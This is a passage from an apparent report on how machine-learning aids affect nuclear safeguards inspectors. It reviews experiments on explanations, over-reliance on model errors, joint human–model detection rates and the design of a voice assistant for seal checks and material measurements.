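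The study measured only whether a map fell on the chest, and a specialist who reads the map closely may get more from it. The margin was also a weak guide, since it ranked right flags above wrong ones only about two-thirds of the time. With labelled cases from the new hospitals, the maps improved detection of some missed findings, but an inspectorate with labelled local cases can also measure the miss rate directly. It would need to measure that rate because at Stanford the convolutional network's sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent.

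Developers who inspect a network's internal features can be misled in a similar way, because changes in those features may not match changes in performance. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) adapted models from one source of gamma spectra to another and plotted their internal features before and after. When both sources were simulations, the features from the two sources matched much better after adaptation, but the model's score for working out a mixture rose only from 0.65 to 0.69. When the new spectra came from a real detector, the match hardly improved, but accuracy rose from 75 to 90 per cent.

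Validation is therefore a better basis for trusting a model than explanation wherever enough labelled cases exist. Without those cases, nobody can verify that the explanations expose errors either, so they can't replace validation. It is safer to give the model a lesser role, such as ordering the queue, until it has a record. The laboratories' case for explanation is stronger when the aim is to find faults during development. An interview published by PNNL (2021) describes explanation as a help in identifying failure modes and deciding whether AI suits a problem.

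### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

Even an accurate explanation protects an inspectorate only if analysts use it to reject wrong outputs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw short reasons written by a language model. The reasons raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

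Participants' overall accuracy still rose by about three percentage points, because most of the advice they accepted was right. An inspectorate can't count on most flags being right. In the camera example, only one flag in 106 was real at the higher threshold, so making inspectors more willing to accept flags in general would mostly lead them to accept more false ones.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right. An inspector who sees a cask label and a map centred on the same object may make a similar mistake by counting them as two pieces of evidence, even though both come from one network.

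Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and people took longer to decide. Expertise helps to some extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, 66 per cent of the tutors' answers were wrong, against 76 per cent of the public's. With written reasons alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

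People do better when an explanation gives them something to check. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues on tables of data and short texts. Showing people similar past cases was the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance. With the tables, people who saw highlighted features did worse than the control group. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people did best with written explanations on logic problems in words, where a reader can follow each step and find the faulty one. Research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) helps explain this pattern. It found that explanations stop people from accepting wrong suggestions only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

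A box around a supposed cask lets an analyst check the model's answer, and a mark showing where on a seal the model found damage may do the same. A saliency map for an enrichment estimate does not, because it may highlight the right peaks in the spectrum even if the model has converted them into the wrong figure.

### What to do with a suspicious map

Suppose that maps from the pond detector keep highlighting the lamps. The inspectorate then has a good reason to collect pictures of casks with the lamps off, and of lit lamps without casks, and to measure the errors in each group. If the detector misses 40 per cent of casks in the dark, the inspectorate can justify rejecting it or limiting its role on the basis of that result. The maps helped by suggesting the test, but the test would have been needed even if they had not highlighted the lamps, because the effect of the lamps may be spread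 over the whole picture.

Changes in the maps may also be a warning sign after the model enters service. In the chest X-ray study, the maps for particular findings changed from one hospital to another, but the direction of the change depended on the finding and the network. A sudden change in the maps at a nuclear plant is therefore a reason to label a new sample of pictures, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. If the model discards pictures, even a good map won't help analysts find a missed cask, because nobody will open the discarded picture.

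Explanations of a model also don't show whether a sign it detects is good evidence of an event. *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2020) separates a model's skill at finding a sign, such as steam above a cooling tower, from the sign's value as evidence. A map centred on the steam may help an analyst confirm that the tower is steaming, but the analyst needs other evidence to judge whether the steam means that a reactor is producing plutonium.

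## Measuring how people respond when the model is wrong

A model's mistakes do harm when the person using it misses them, so an inspectorate needs to know how many of these mistakes its inspectors catch. Testing the model alone can't measure this. The test has to give people a mixture of right and wrong outputs and record what they do with each. It can also measure over-reliance. If people find 74 per cent of targets when working alone, but only 52 per cent of those that a model has left unmarked, the gap of 22 percentage points is a measure of how far they relied on the model instead of searching for themselves.

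### Finding a T among Ls

Sandia's advice to prefer false alarms came from experiments of this kind. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five of them. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly centred, and the other letters were L-like shapes with the crossbar off centre. Participants clicked "Target Present" or "Target Absent" for each of 120 images, 72 of which (60 per cent) contained a T. They got no feedback on their answers.

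In the first experiment, participants worked without help. In the other four, a blue box marked any letter that a machine learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers actually placed the boxes themselves, without a model, so that they could fix the number of errors exactly and ensure that the images with errors were no harder than the rest. The errors were false alarms, misses, and combined errors, in which the image had a T but the box marked an L.

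The instructions warned that the boxes might not always be accurate. They also described the boxes as a way to search faster, and told participants to answer correctly whatever the box showed.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned two dollars each. Ten extra images showed instructions for which button to click. The researchers excluded anyone who got three or more of these wrong, and anyone who scored below 60 per cent on the real images, since a person could reach 60 per cent by always answering "present".

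| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Took part | Excluded | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (no boxes) | 58 | 21 | 37 |
| 2 | Model accuracy, from 50% to 95% | 216 | 8 | 208 |
| 3 | Model accuracy and type of error | 669 | 82 | 587 |
| 4 | Which images the instructions called important | 347 | 44 | 303 |
| 5 | Which model errors the instructions warned about | 345 | 45 | 300 |

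Working alone, people were right on 80 per cent of images, close to the overall baseline of 79 per cent from Gastelum and colleagues. They found about 74 per cent of the Ts.

In the second experiment, overall accuracy rose from 87 per cent with a model that was right half the time to 97 per cent with one that was right 95 per cent of the time. Comparing the 87 per cent with the accuracy of people working alone overstates how much the poor model helped, because the two groups differed. So many people had clicked at random in the first experiment that the researchers restricted the second to workers with a "master" qualification, which Mechanical Turk gives to people who consistently produce good data. No other experiment tested a model that was less than 70 per cent accurate. When ordinary workers used a 70 per cent accurate model, overall accuracy ranged from 80 to 91 per cent, and the bottom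 of that range is no better than working alone.

### Which errors people overlooked

When the box was right, nearly everyone agreed with it. The next table gives the share of the model's errors that people corrected. The master workers saw a mix of all three kinds of error, while each group of ordinary workers in the table saw only one kind.

| | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
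| False alarms, master workers | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Misses, master workers | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| False alarms, ordinary workers | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Misses, ordinary workers | 48% | 43% | 37% |

Misses were much harder to correct for both groups. People in the first experiment, who had no boxes, were more likely to find a T than the master workers were to find one that the model had missed.

The table also suggests that people overlook more errors as the model improves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Master workers' detection of false alarms fell significantly between the 50 and the 95 per cent model. For misses, Matzen and colleagues describe little or no decline, and the 52 per cent figure is based on four misses per person. The downward trend among ordinary workers was not significant. The last two experiments showed no steady pattern, and in the fifth, people caught fewer false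 alarms with the 70 per cent model than with the better ones. It is safest to assume that people overlook many misses at any level of accuracy and that a very good model may make them somewhat more careless.

Participants differed much more than the averages suggest. In the groups that saw only false alarms, most people caught nearly all of them, but five people with the 70 per cent model and 11 with the 90 per cent model, in groups of about 30, accepted almost every one. Hardly anyone was close to the average of 64 per cent. If a third of an inspectorate's staff accepted almost every false alarm, a third of its facilities would effectively have no human check on these errors, and the average would not show which ones.

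Response times help to explain the errors. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than people who rejected one, so they had probably not looked closely at the letter in the box. People who missed the T spent about as long on the image as those who found it, so many of them had looked and not seen it. An inspectorate might reduce the number of false alarms accepted by making inspectors open each flagged image at full size before they can accept it. This would not prevent misses, which may require sharper images or a second inspector.

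A wrong box can also draw people away from the real target. In an experiment that Gastelum and colleagues presented in 2020, people found 75 per cent of the targets that the model had simply missed, about the same as without help. They were right on only 68 per cent of the images where it had marked something else instead. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search* (2016) describes the same effect in a 1993 study of radiology residents. Circles on chest X-rays helped the residents judge tumours inside the circled area, but they detected fewer tumours outside it. The circled area held a tumour in only half of the trials, so the circle was no guide to whether one was present.

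At the end of the second experiment, participants estimated how accurate the model had been. Of the 208, 68 chose the right figure, 98 went too low and 42 too high. Among those who used the 50 per cent model, people who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67 per cent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated correctly. Too much trust may have made them careless, or they may have thought well of the model because they didn't notice its errors. Asking inspectors to rate a tool therefore can't replace measuring what they do with it.

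### Instructions and warnings

In the fourth and fifth experiments, ordinary workers saw the same images as the master workers, with one more screen of instructions. The table shows how many of the model's misses they found.

| What the instructions stressed | 70% model | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify every image correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
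| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Look out for model errors of any kind | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Look out for the model's misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Warning people about misses barely helped them find any. Telling them that the images *without* a T mattered most did help, because they spent longer checking that the images without a box were empty and found some of the missed Ts. The warning didn't give them a task like this. For camera review, this would mean asking inspectors to confirm that the unflagged pictures are harmless, rather than reminding them that the detector makes mistakes. A general warning about model errors also led to fewer misses and false alarms than the plain instruction to be accurate.

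Matzen and colleagues compare this with experiments by Kunar and Watson on computer marks in cancer detection. Warning people that relying on the marks might lead them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use the marks at all improved their performance where the marks were wrong. An inspectorate that had to tell its analysts to ignore a tool's output would have little reason to keep the tool on.

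The choice of workers mattered more than the wording of the instructions. Master workers given no special instructions found 52 to 67 per cent of the misses on these same images, more than any group of ordinary workers did.

The mix of errors also made a difference. When the model was 90 per cent accurate and two-thirds of its errors were false alarms, ordinary workers caught 89 per cent of the false alarms and 44 per cent of the misses. When only a third of the errors were false alarms, they caught 50 per cent of the false alarms and 26 per cent of the misses. The difference was significant only for false alarms, but it fits the idea that obvious mistakes keep people alert to less obvious ones, which is a further argument for a low threshold. However, the paper also cites earlier research that points the other way. People who had to keep up a tracking task while watching an automated alarm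 did worse when the alarm was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, because every alert took time to check.

### Cooling towers and nuclear experts

Anyone can tell a T from an L, given a moment to look. For a task closer to safeguards work, the Sandia group asked participants whether photographs of real sites contained a hyperboloid cooling tower, the wide, waisted kind found at many power stations. The distractors included smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam with no visible source. The simulated model was right 80 per cent of the time.

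The results changed with online participants. In the letter task, false alarms had lowered people's accuracy only when the model was at its highest level of accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) shows that in the tower task they lowered it when the model was 80 per cent accurate. In *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021), adding the model's outputs lowered accuracy on pictures without a tower, although the same kind of help had raised it in the letter task. The model's boxes are easy to check only for someone who knows what should be inside them.

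The researchers then gave the task to a few nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia. Correct outputs helped the experts, and wrong ones left them no worse off than if they had no model. The novices gained most from correct boxes but were also more likely to misjudge a picture with a wrong output than with none. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues) adds that novices relied on the model more than experts did for the hardest pictures, where they were least likely to catch its mistakes.

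This is encouraging for an inspectorate staffed by experts, but results from a small group can't rule out a sizeable effect. Suppose ten experts each judged eight towers that the model had missed and eight with no model, and found 74 per cent of the towers in each case. The true difference could still be about 14 percentage points in either direction, and more if the experts differed much from one another. Even experts may behave like novices when the equipment is unfamiliar, as Gastelum and colleagues point out, so we can't tell from an inspector's job title how well they will catch errors.

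In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) conclude from the contrast between letters and towers that an organisation should test the effect of a model's outputs in the setting where people will use them.

### Experts reading documents

Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested derivative classifiers on text. These technical experts decide whether a document contains classified information by comparing it with an official guide, and information they miss could be released.

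Fourteen of them each judged 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system, of which 16 were classified. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. Some suggestions came from a machine learning model and showed a score, a list of key terms and highlighting in the text. Others came from a model built on the rules in the guide.

Correct suggestions made the experts better at telling classified from unclassified text, and wrong ones made them worse. When the machine learning model wrongly called a classified excerpt "unclassified", their accuracy fell 25 per cent below the level without a suggestion. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the rule-based model made the same mistake. Stites and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, since the machine learning model still displayed its terms and score while the rule-based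 model displayed nothing. That would fit other evidence that explanations can make people accept wrong outputs. But the two suggestions differed in source as well as explanation, and each person can have seen only about two classified excerpts of the kind that caused the drop.

The second experiment was smaller but more realistic. Seven experts read full documents of up to 113 pages, with suggestions from the rule-based model and an interactive version of the guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut their reading time by 42 per cent. If accuracy doubled, it can't have been much above 50 per cent without help, so the task was hard even for experts. The effect of wrong suggestions was too uncertain to interpret, because the confidence interval ran from an 85 per cent loss to a 113 per cent gain.

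The experts also rated their own confidence, and they were more confident when they accepted a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. An inspectorate that sent a second reader only the cases the first reader was unsure about would therefore tend to send the ones the first reader had got right. The figures are averages from seven people, but an inspectorate can easily guard against this risk by choosing some of the cases for second reading at random.

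### The detection rate of analyst and model together

These results become more useful when combined into one figure, the share of real targets that the analyst and the model find between them. Let *s* be the model's hit rate, *c* the share of its hits that the analyst accepts, and *r* the share of its misses that the analyst finds anyway. Then

D = s·c + (1 − s)·r.

The first term covers the targets that the model marks, and the second covers those it misses. In the second experiment, the 90 per cent model made 12 errors in 120 images, four of each kind. Counting combined errors as misses, it failed to mark eight of the 72 Ts, so s = 64/72, or 0.89. For *c*, the best published figure is the 98.8 per cent of correct outputs that participants with the 50 per cent model answered correctly. Master workers found 52 per cent of the misses. Together that gives

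D = 0.89 × 0.988 + 0.11 × 0.52 = 0.94.

The table does the same for the other models. It also includes the ordinary workers who saw the same images but were told only to classify everything correctly. Their results are based on the assumption that they accepted correct boxes as readily.

| Model accuracy | s | r, master workers | D | r, ordinary workers | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 88% | 0.28 | 75% |
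| 80% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 92% | 0.20 | 81% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.52 | 94% | 0.30 | 91% |

In the first experiment, ordinary workers without a model found 74 per cent of the Ts. Master workers beat that rate with every model, but some of them might have beaten it without one, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary workers who had a model. With the 70 per cent model, ordinary workers found 75 per cent of the Ts, almost the same as without one.

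Their overall accuracy looks better, at 83 per cent with the model against 80 per cent unaided. But they caught only 41 per cent of the false alarms and 28 per cent of the plain misses, so for the total to reach 83 per cent, they must have answered roughly 70 per cent of the combined errors correctly. They probably accepted the wrong box, clicked "present" and were right by accident, since it is hard to see how they could have found the T so often when a box marked something else. Much of the model's apparent benefit would then come from the way answers were scored.

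Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate at which a model starts to help. If *u* is the rate at which people find targets unaided, then D is greater than *u* when

s > (u − r) / (c − r).

With *u* = 0.74 and *c* = 0.988, a model must flag 65 per cent of targets if analysts find 28 per cent of the unflagged ones (*r* = 0.28), but only 24 per cent if they find 66 per cent. If nobody looks at unflagged material, *r* is zero and the model must flag 75 per cent. Whether a model helps or hinders analysts can therefore depend on how carefully they search the material it leaves unflagged.

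Carelessness can also cancel part of an improvement in the model. Among the master workers, moving from the 80 to the 90 per cent model raised D from 91.7 to 93.6 per cent. D would have risen to 95.3 per cent if they had still found 67 per cent of the misses, so the fall in *r* removed nearly half the gain. The estimate of *r* is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.40 to 0.64, but D varies only from 92 to 95 per cent across that range.

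Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to aim for reasonable accuracy and early use rather than small further gains. That advice suits many tasks, but it undervalues accuracy in verification. The master workers missed 12 per cent of targets with the 70 per cent model and 6 per cent with the 90 per cent model. If each missed target were a diverted cask, halving the number would justify considerable delay.

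D can't stand alone, because an analyst who marks every picture as suspicious will find every target. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes the standard framework for separating the two, signal detection theory, which applies equally to people, machines and combinations of them. Its measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(share of harmless images wrongly marked),

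where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means guessing, and an analyst who simply says "present" more often raises both terms. In the 79 per cent baseline, people found 72 per cent of targets and wrongly marked 10 per cent of empty images, for a d′ of about 1.9.

The joint false alarm rate follows the same pattern as D. With the 70 per cent model, a quarter of the empty images carried a box, and the ordinary workers accepted 59 per cent of those. Adding the few false alarms they would raise on empty images without a box gives a rate of about 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent unaided. These workers also detected no more with the model than they would have alone.

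### How far the results carry over to inspectors

The participants had little reason to try hard. With the 90 per cent model, one unboxed image in 12 contained a T that the model had missed. An unaided search took about five seconds, so someone who checked every unboxed image would search for about a minute per missed T, and might still not see it. For a two-dollar job, skipping the search is sensible. An inspector looking for undeclared plutonium has better reasons to search, so the experiments may overstate how much inspectors would over-rely on a model.

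The exclusion rule adds to the exaggeration. It removed more than a third of participants from the first experiment, mostly people who clicked without looking. In the later experiments, a person who copied the 90 per cent accurate model without examining a single letter would have scored about 90 per cent and not been excluded. The figures for misses therefore come partly from people who were not trying, unlike the unaided rate.

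Wrong predictions can mislead even professionals doing a familiar kind of task. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how worried they were about intensive care patients, with and without AI predictions. When the predictions were most accurate, the nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. When the predictions were misleading, the nurses did much worse.

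The experiments probably overstate how well people would perform in verification, where real targets are rare. Matzen and colleagues note from earlier research on visual search that people overlook rare things more often, so both *u* and *r* would probably fall. The value of *c* could fall too. Participants accepted nearly every correct box because most boxes were correct (78 per cent with the 80 per cent model), whereas in the camera example fewer than one flag in 100 is real. If inspectors there recognised only 80 per cent of the real ones, a detector with a hit rate of 95 per cent would give a joint rate of about 76 per cent. Laboratory experiments with common targets cannot show whether inspectors would miss that many.

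The value of *r* also depends on the model's role, which the experiments held fixed by having people judge every image. If inspectors see only a small sample of the unflagged images, the second term of the formula is close to zero, and the joint rate is little more than the model's hit rate multiplied by the inspectors' attention to flags.

### What an inspectorate would have to run on its own staff

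An inspectorate needs to measure *u*, *s*, *c* and *r* on its own people, with the software they use. Each person should begin without the model. In *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search*, participants first searched for Ts unaided, and the experimenters then matched the simulated AI's accuracy to each person's own. An inspectorate would not need the matching, but the unaided searches would let it compare each inspector's *r* with the same inspector's *u*. It should give different inspectors different halves of the pictures without the model, so that a difference in difficulty between the halves doesn't look like an effect of the model.

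The wrong outputs should include the failures found in testing, such as casks hidden by steam, and some that are badly misleading. The group behind the nursing experiment calls its method Joint Activity Testing, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. Dane Morey, the study's first author, argues there that because no algorithm is perfect, people and AI together must be able to cope when the AI performs poorly. A test with only typical errors would not show whether they can cope with severe ones.

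Inspectors should mark the object they have found, so that nobody gets credit for accepting a box around the wrong object. The software should log whether they open each picture and how long they spend on it, to distinguish inspectors who don't look from those who look but miss the object. The test should include equipment that inspectors rarely see, and it should run under the usual deadlines, since inspectors may search more carefully when they have more time.

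The number of people tested matters more for estimating *r* than the number of pictures each person sees. The master workers' success at finding misses had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. With that spread, estimating *r* to within 10 points takes about 50 people. Showing each person more misses would help little, because the standard deviation was still 34 points among ordinary workers who saw 36 misses each. Fifty people would be nearly a fifth of the IAEA's field inspectors. A smaller inspectorate would have to settle for a rough estimate, but even that can reveal that some inspectors accept everything.

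A single session is too short to test inspectors at a realistic base rate. If 20 of 100,000 pictures contain targets and each picture takes five seconds to review, an inspector would need about 139 hours to see all 20. Testers can instead mix known cases into ordinary review over several months, such as archived pictures of declared cask movements with the model's flag removed. The software must remove these pictures before anything enters the record, and staff should know that they exist but not which ones they are. Knowing this may make staff more alert than usual, which would give the inspectorate a reason to continue the practice after the test.

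The measurements are no longer valid once the model changes, because a better detector gives inspectors fewer errors to practise on and may change how carefully they look. Until then, the results should limit what the inspectorate says about its reviews. If its inspectors find only a third of what the model misses, it shouldn't say that a human checked the unflagged pictures they glanced at.

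## Choosing what the tool tells the inspector

The way the software presents its output affects how many errors inspectors overlook. Suppose an assistant program examines a seal and finds a suspicious scratch. It could report only that the seal shows signs of tampering, or it could add the position of the scratch, a confidence figure, the result of the last inspection or a suggestion to scan again. Each addition takes up some of the inspector's attention and may make the decision better or worse.

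### Marks on the image and beside it

In an early version of Sandia's search for a T among Ls, Gastelum (2020) compared five ways of displaying the simulated model's output. Three marked the picture with a box, a heat map or a mask that shaded the object. The other two put a histogram or a sentence beside the picture. One sentence, for example, located the target in the top left quadrant.

Across the displays, a correct mark raised the share of Ts that people found from 74 per cent to over 90 per cent, and cut their average time from 4.3 seconds to under 2.9. Marks on the picture improved both accuracy and speed more than information beside it, as one would expect, since a sentence about a quadrant still leaves a quarter of the image to search. When the model marked a harmless letter in an image without a T, people were about as accurate as without help, but they took 6.2 seconds instead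 of 5.85.

Unless the display was a sentence, an image in which the model had found nothing looked the same as an image shown without a model. In an inspection, an unmarked image could also mean that the software had failed to process it. A short message such as "processed, nothing found" would remove that doubt, but it might also encourage inspectors to stop searching.

### The seal check

Inspectors can't always look at a screen. They may be wearing protective equipment in a loud plant, with divided attention and little time. Sandia therefore began to study voice assistants. In *Building Trust in Safeguards Voice User Interfaces*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues chose checking seals and measuring nuclear material as the two inspection tasks for the experiments. The assistant, VAL, was a simulation, so the researchers could control exactly when it would be wrong. In *Is this nuclear material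 secure?*, Divis, Coram and colleagues (2024) ran the first study of the seal task as a foundation for later experiments on what VAL should add to its reports.

*Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors* (Coram, Divis and colleagues, 2024) describes two of those later experiments. Participants looked at pictures of 75 seals. For each one, VAL gave the seal's number and reported either signs of tampering or normal wear. The participant then decided whether to keep the seal or remove and replace it.

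| VAL's report | Condition of the seal | Trials | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Tampered | 20 | Remove |
| Normal wear | Tampered | 5 | Remove |
| Tampering | Worn | 10 | Keep |
| Normal wear, right number | Worn | 32 | Keep |
| Normal wear, wrong number | Worn | 8 | Remove |

VAL was right about tampering in 80 per cent of trials, and right about both the tampering and the number in 69 per cent.

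The location experiment had 237 participants. Some heard only that a seal showed signs of tampering, while others also heard that the signs were "on the front" or, more precisely, "on the front lower left". The confidence experiment had 158 participants. VAL gave some no confidence information and others a word such as "medium", a rounded figure such as 70 per cent, or a more precise one such as 64.8 per cent. In both experiments, VAL added this information only when it reported tampering, which it did in 30 of the 75 trials.

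When VAL was wrong about tampering, people agreed with it in about a third of trials. Those who heard confidence information agreed with its errors less often and were faster when they correctly disagreed. In *Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface for a Nuclear Material Measurement*, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2024) link the improvement to low confidence in particular. A wrong report slowed people down less when it came with low confidence, and they judged those seals more accurately. But ratings of VAL's trustworthiness and reliability did not differ significantly between people who heard confidence information and those who did not.

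Telling people the location of the reported tampering had nearly the opposite effect. They gave slightly higher ratings for trust and reliability but did not become significantly better at rejecting VAL's errors. They also took longer when they wrongly agreed with VAL. Perhaps they searched the place VAL had indicated and convinced themselves that an ordinary scratch was tampering.

The contrast in trust is less certain than the effect on decisions, because the confidence experiment was smaller. If its four groups were equal in size, only about 40 people heard no confidence information. An experiment of that size would miss a real rise in trust of half a standard deviation about one time in five, and could easily miss a rise as small as the one from location. The level of detail made no significant difference, but groups this small can't show that "medium" and "64.8%" work equally well, only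 that any difference is probably not large. Most participants preferred the more precise location, and either words or rounded figures for confidence, though they also tended to favour whichever version they had heard.

People often failed to notice when VAL gave the wrong seal number, and they failed more often if they were in a group that heard locations or confidence levels. VAL gave neither on the trials with wrong numbers, so the extra words can't have distracted people at that moment. More likely, they learned from hearing details about tampering on other trials that tampering was what mattered. In a real inspection, inspectors who miss a wrong number could attach a result to the wrong container.

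### Which seal errors the confidence figure prevents

The confidence information helped people reject false reports of tampering. For seals, believing a false report is the less serious error, since it leads someone to replace a good seal. The more serious error is to leave a tampered seal in place because VAL has reported normal wear, and VAL gave no confidence information with those reports. An assistant could report "normal wear, low confidence", but these experiments did not test that.

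A low confidence figure can also lead people to reject a correct report. If it made participants reject two more of the 10 false reports of tampering and one more of the 20 true ones, their overall accuracy would rise. So would their pay, because they earned three cents for any correct answer. An inspector who made the same changes would spare two intact seals but leave one tampered seal in place.

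The trade-off changes when tampering is rare. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 24,000 seals that the IAEA verifies in a year had been tampered with, a detector with VAL's error rates would catch about 19 of the 24 tampered seals and raise about 4,800 false reports. The same changes in behaviour would prevent about 960 replacements for each additional tampered seal left in place. To decide whether to accept this trade-off, an inspectorate should count how often staff reject true reports as well as false ones.

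The figure would also need correcting for the base rate. In the experiment, two-thirds of VAL's tampering reports were right, so a typical figure of 65 or 70 per cent was about correct on average. If one seal in 1,000 had been tampered with, only 0.4 per cent of such reports would be right.

### Checking a seal again

VAL could also propose another check. *Second Chances* (Howell, Divis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the seal task, in which VAL suggested a repeat, required one or did neither. According to Gastelum and colleagues' presentation, the suggestions and requirements came on trials where VAL's confidence was low, so they were another way to tell the inspector about low confidence, using an action instead of a number.

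People who heard suggestions trusted VAL more. They were also more accurate on seals that VAL had correctly reported as free of tampering, but slower on false reports of tampering. Confidence figures had made people faster on false reports without changing their trust. A confidence figure may help someone dismiss a doubtful report, while a suggestion gives them more to do before they decide. The extra time is a drawback only if it doesn't improve the decision.

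Gastelum and colleagues observed that users preferred an optional repeat to a required one, even when they behaved the same in both cases. This is a reason to prefer suggestions for routine work, but not evidence that requirements lead to worse decisions. Where a repeat is important, an inspectorate can require it, though this is likely to cause some annoyance.

To be useful, a repeat check also has to produce new information. If the software runs the same network on the same photograph, it will usually give the same answer, and an inspector may mistake that for confirmation. Running the network on a new photograph, taken from another angle or under a different lamp, may correct an error in the first result.

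### The material measurement

In the second task, VAL reported aloud a measurement from a simulated detector, and participants compared it with a written list of declared values. Gastelum and colleagues chose this task because it forces people to rely on the assistant. Participants never saw the measurement, so they could not check it by eye. In the seal task, they could usually ignore VAL and still do reasonably well because most of the evidence was in the picture.

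The researchers varied whether participants could repeat a measurement, what history they received, and how precisely the mass was reported. One group could not repeat a measurement, another always could, and a third heard a suggestion to do so when the reading was near the edge of the acceptable range or far outside it. Every participant worked under three history conditions: no history, an earlier measurement of the same container, and a statement that the container had been easy or difficult to measure. The same mass was given as 3, 3.1, 3.09 or 3.094 grams. Participants reported their confidence after each trial.

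The presentation gives no participant numbers for these experiments, and its results were preliminary. People followed the suggestions to measure again, but their trust in VAL did not change significantly. History made no large difference to trust either, and the team had not finished analysing how it affected speed and accuracy. The result for precision was not yet available.

*Second Chances* (2026) reports that most participants trusted all versions about equally, and that those who noticed a difference favoured the one that suggested repeats. People also responded faster and complied more often when VAL recommended a new measurement. Suggested repeats therefore affected trust less than in the seal task, and speed improved, whereas before it had partly worsened. Higher compliance does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, because an inspector who repeats a measurement still has to decide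 what to do when the two readings disagree.

How the inspector uses a repeat reading can matter more than whether the assistant suggests one. Suppose a reading is acceptable if it falls within two standard deviations of the declared value, and all the measurement error is random. If someone has removed enough material to shift the true value by two standard deviations, a single reading will fall outside the range half the time. Now suppose the inspector repeats every reading that falls outside the range and accepts the container if the second one falls inside. The chance of detection drops to a quarter, because both readings must fall outside. False alarms also drop, from 4.6 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, so everyone may think the procedure is working well.

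If the inspector instead measures every container twice, averages the readings and narrows the range to suit the average, detection rises to about 80 per cent with false alarms still at 4.6 per cent. Averaging doesn't remove systematic error, however. An inspectorate should fix the rule for combining readings before anyone sees the first one.

### History and decimal places

An earlier measurement can help an inspector notice a change. Coram and colleagues give the example of a container measured at 3.1 per cent enrichment now and 3.0 per cent at a previous inspection. The agreement adds little reassurance if both values came from the same detector with the same systematic error. The inspector should also know whether the earlier value was a verified measurement or the operator's declaration, since agreement with a declaration can't confirm it.

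Telling the inspector how difficult a container is to measure is riskier. It gives the inspector more reason to take a discrepancy seriously if the container is easy to measure, but an excuse to ignore one if it is difficult. An operator who wanted to remove material would therefore have reason to choose a difficult container. It would be safer for the tool to state a wider uncertainty for difficult containers, based on past repeat measurements, and to use that uncertainty to set the acceptable range. The inspector would then see how much material could be missing from a difficult container without being detected.

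Designers can choose the number of digits from the instrument's precision, without surveying users. Suppose a mass measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05 grams. Rounding to the nearest gram turns 3.094 into 3 and could hide a loss of several tenths of a gram. Rounding to one decimal place increases the effective standard deviation by about 15 per cent, while rounding to two places adds almost nothing. The third decimal place is noise that a listener may mistake for accuracy. "3.09 grams, plus or minus 0.05" would convey the precision better than "3.094 grams", although it takes longer to say. When the comparison with the declared value decides whether an inspector raises a query, the software should calculate with the unrounded value and round only what the inspector hears.

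### When trust and performance part ways

In the seal task, location information raised trust but did not make people significantly better at rejecting errors, while confidence information improved error rejection but not trust. Developers often judge a display by asking users whether they trust it. By that measure, location information would have looked better than confidence information, and developers would have missed that people overlooked more seal numbers with either one.

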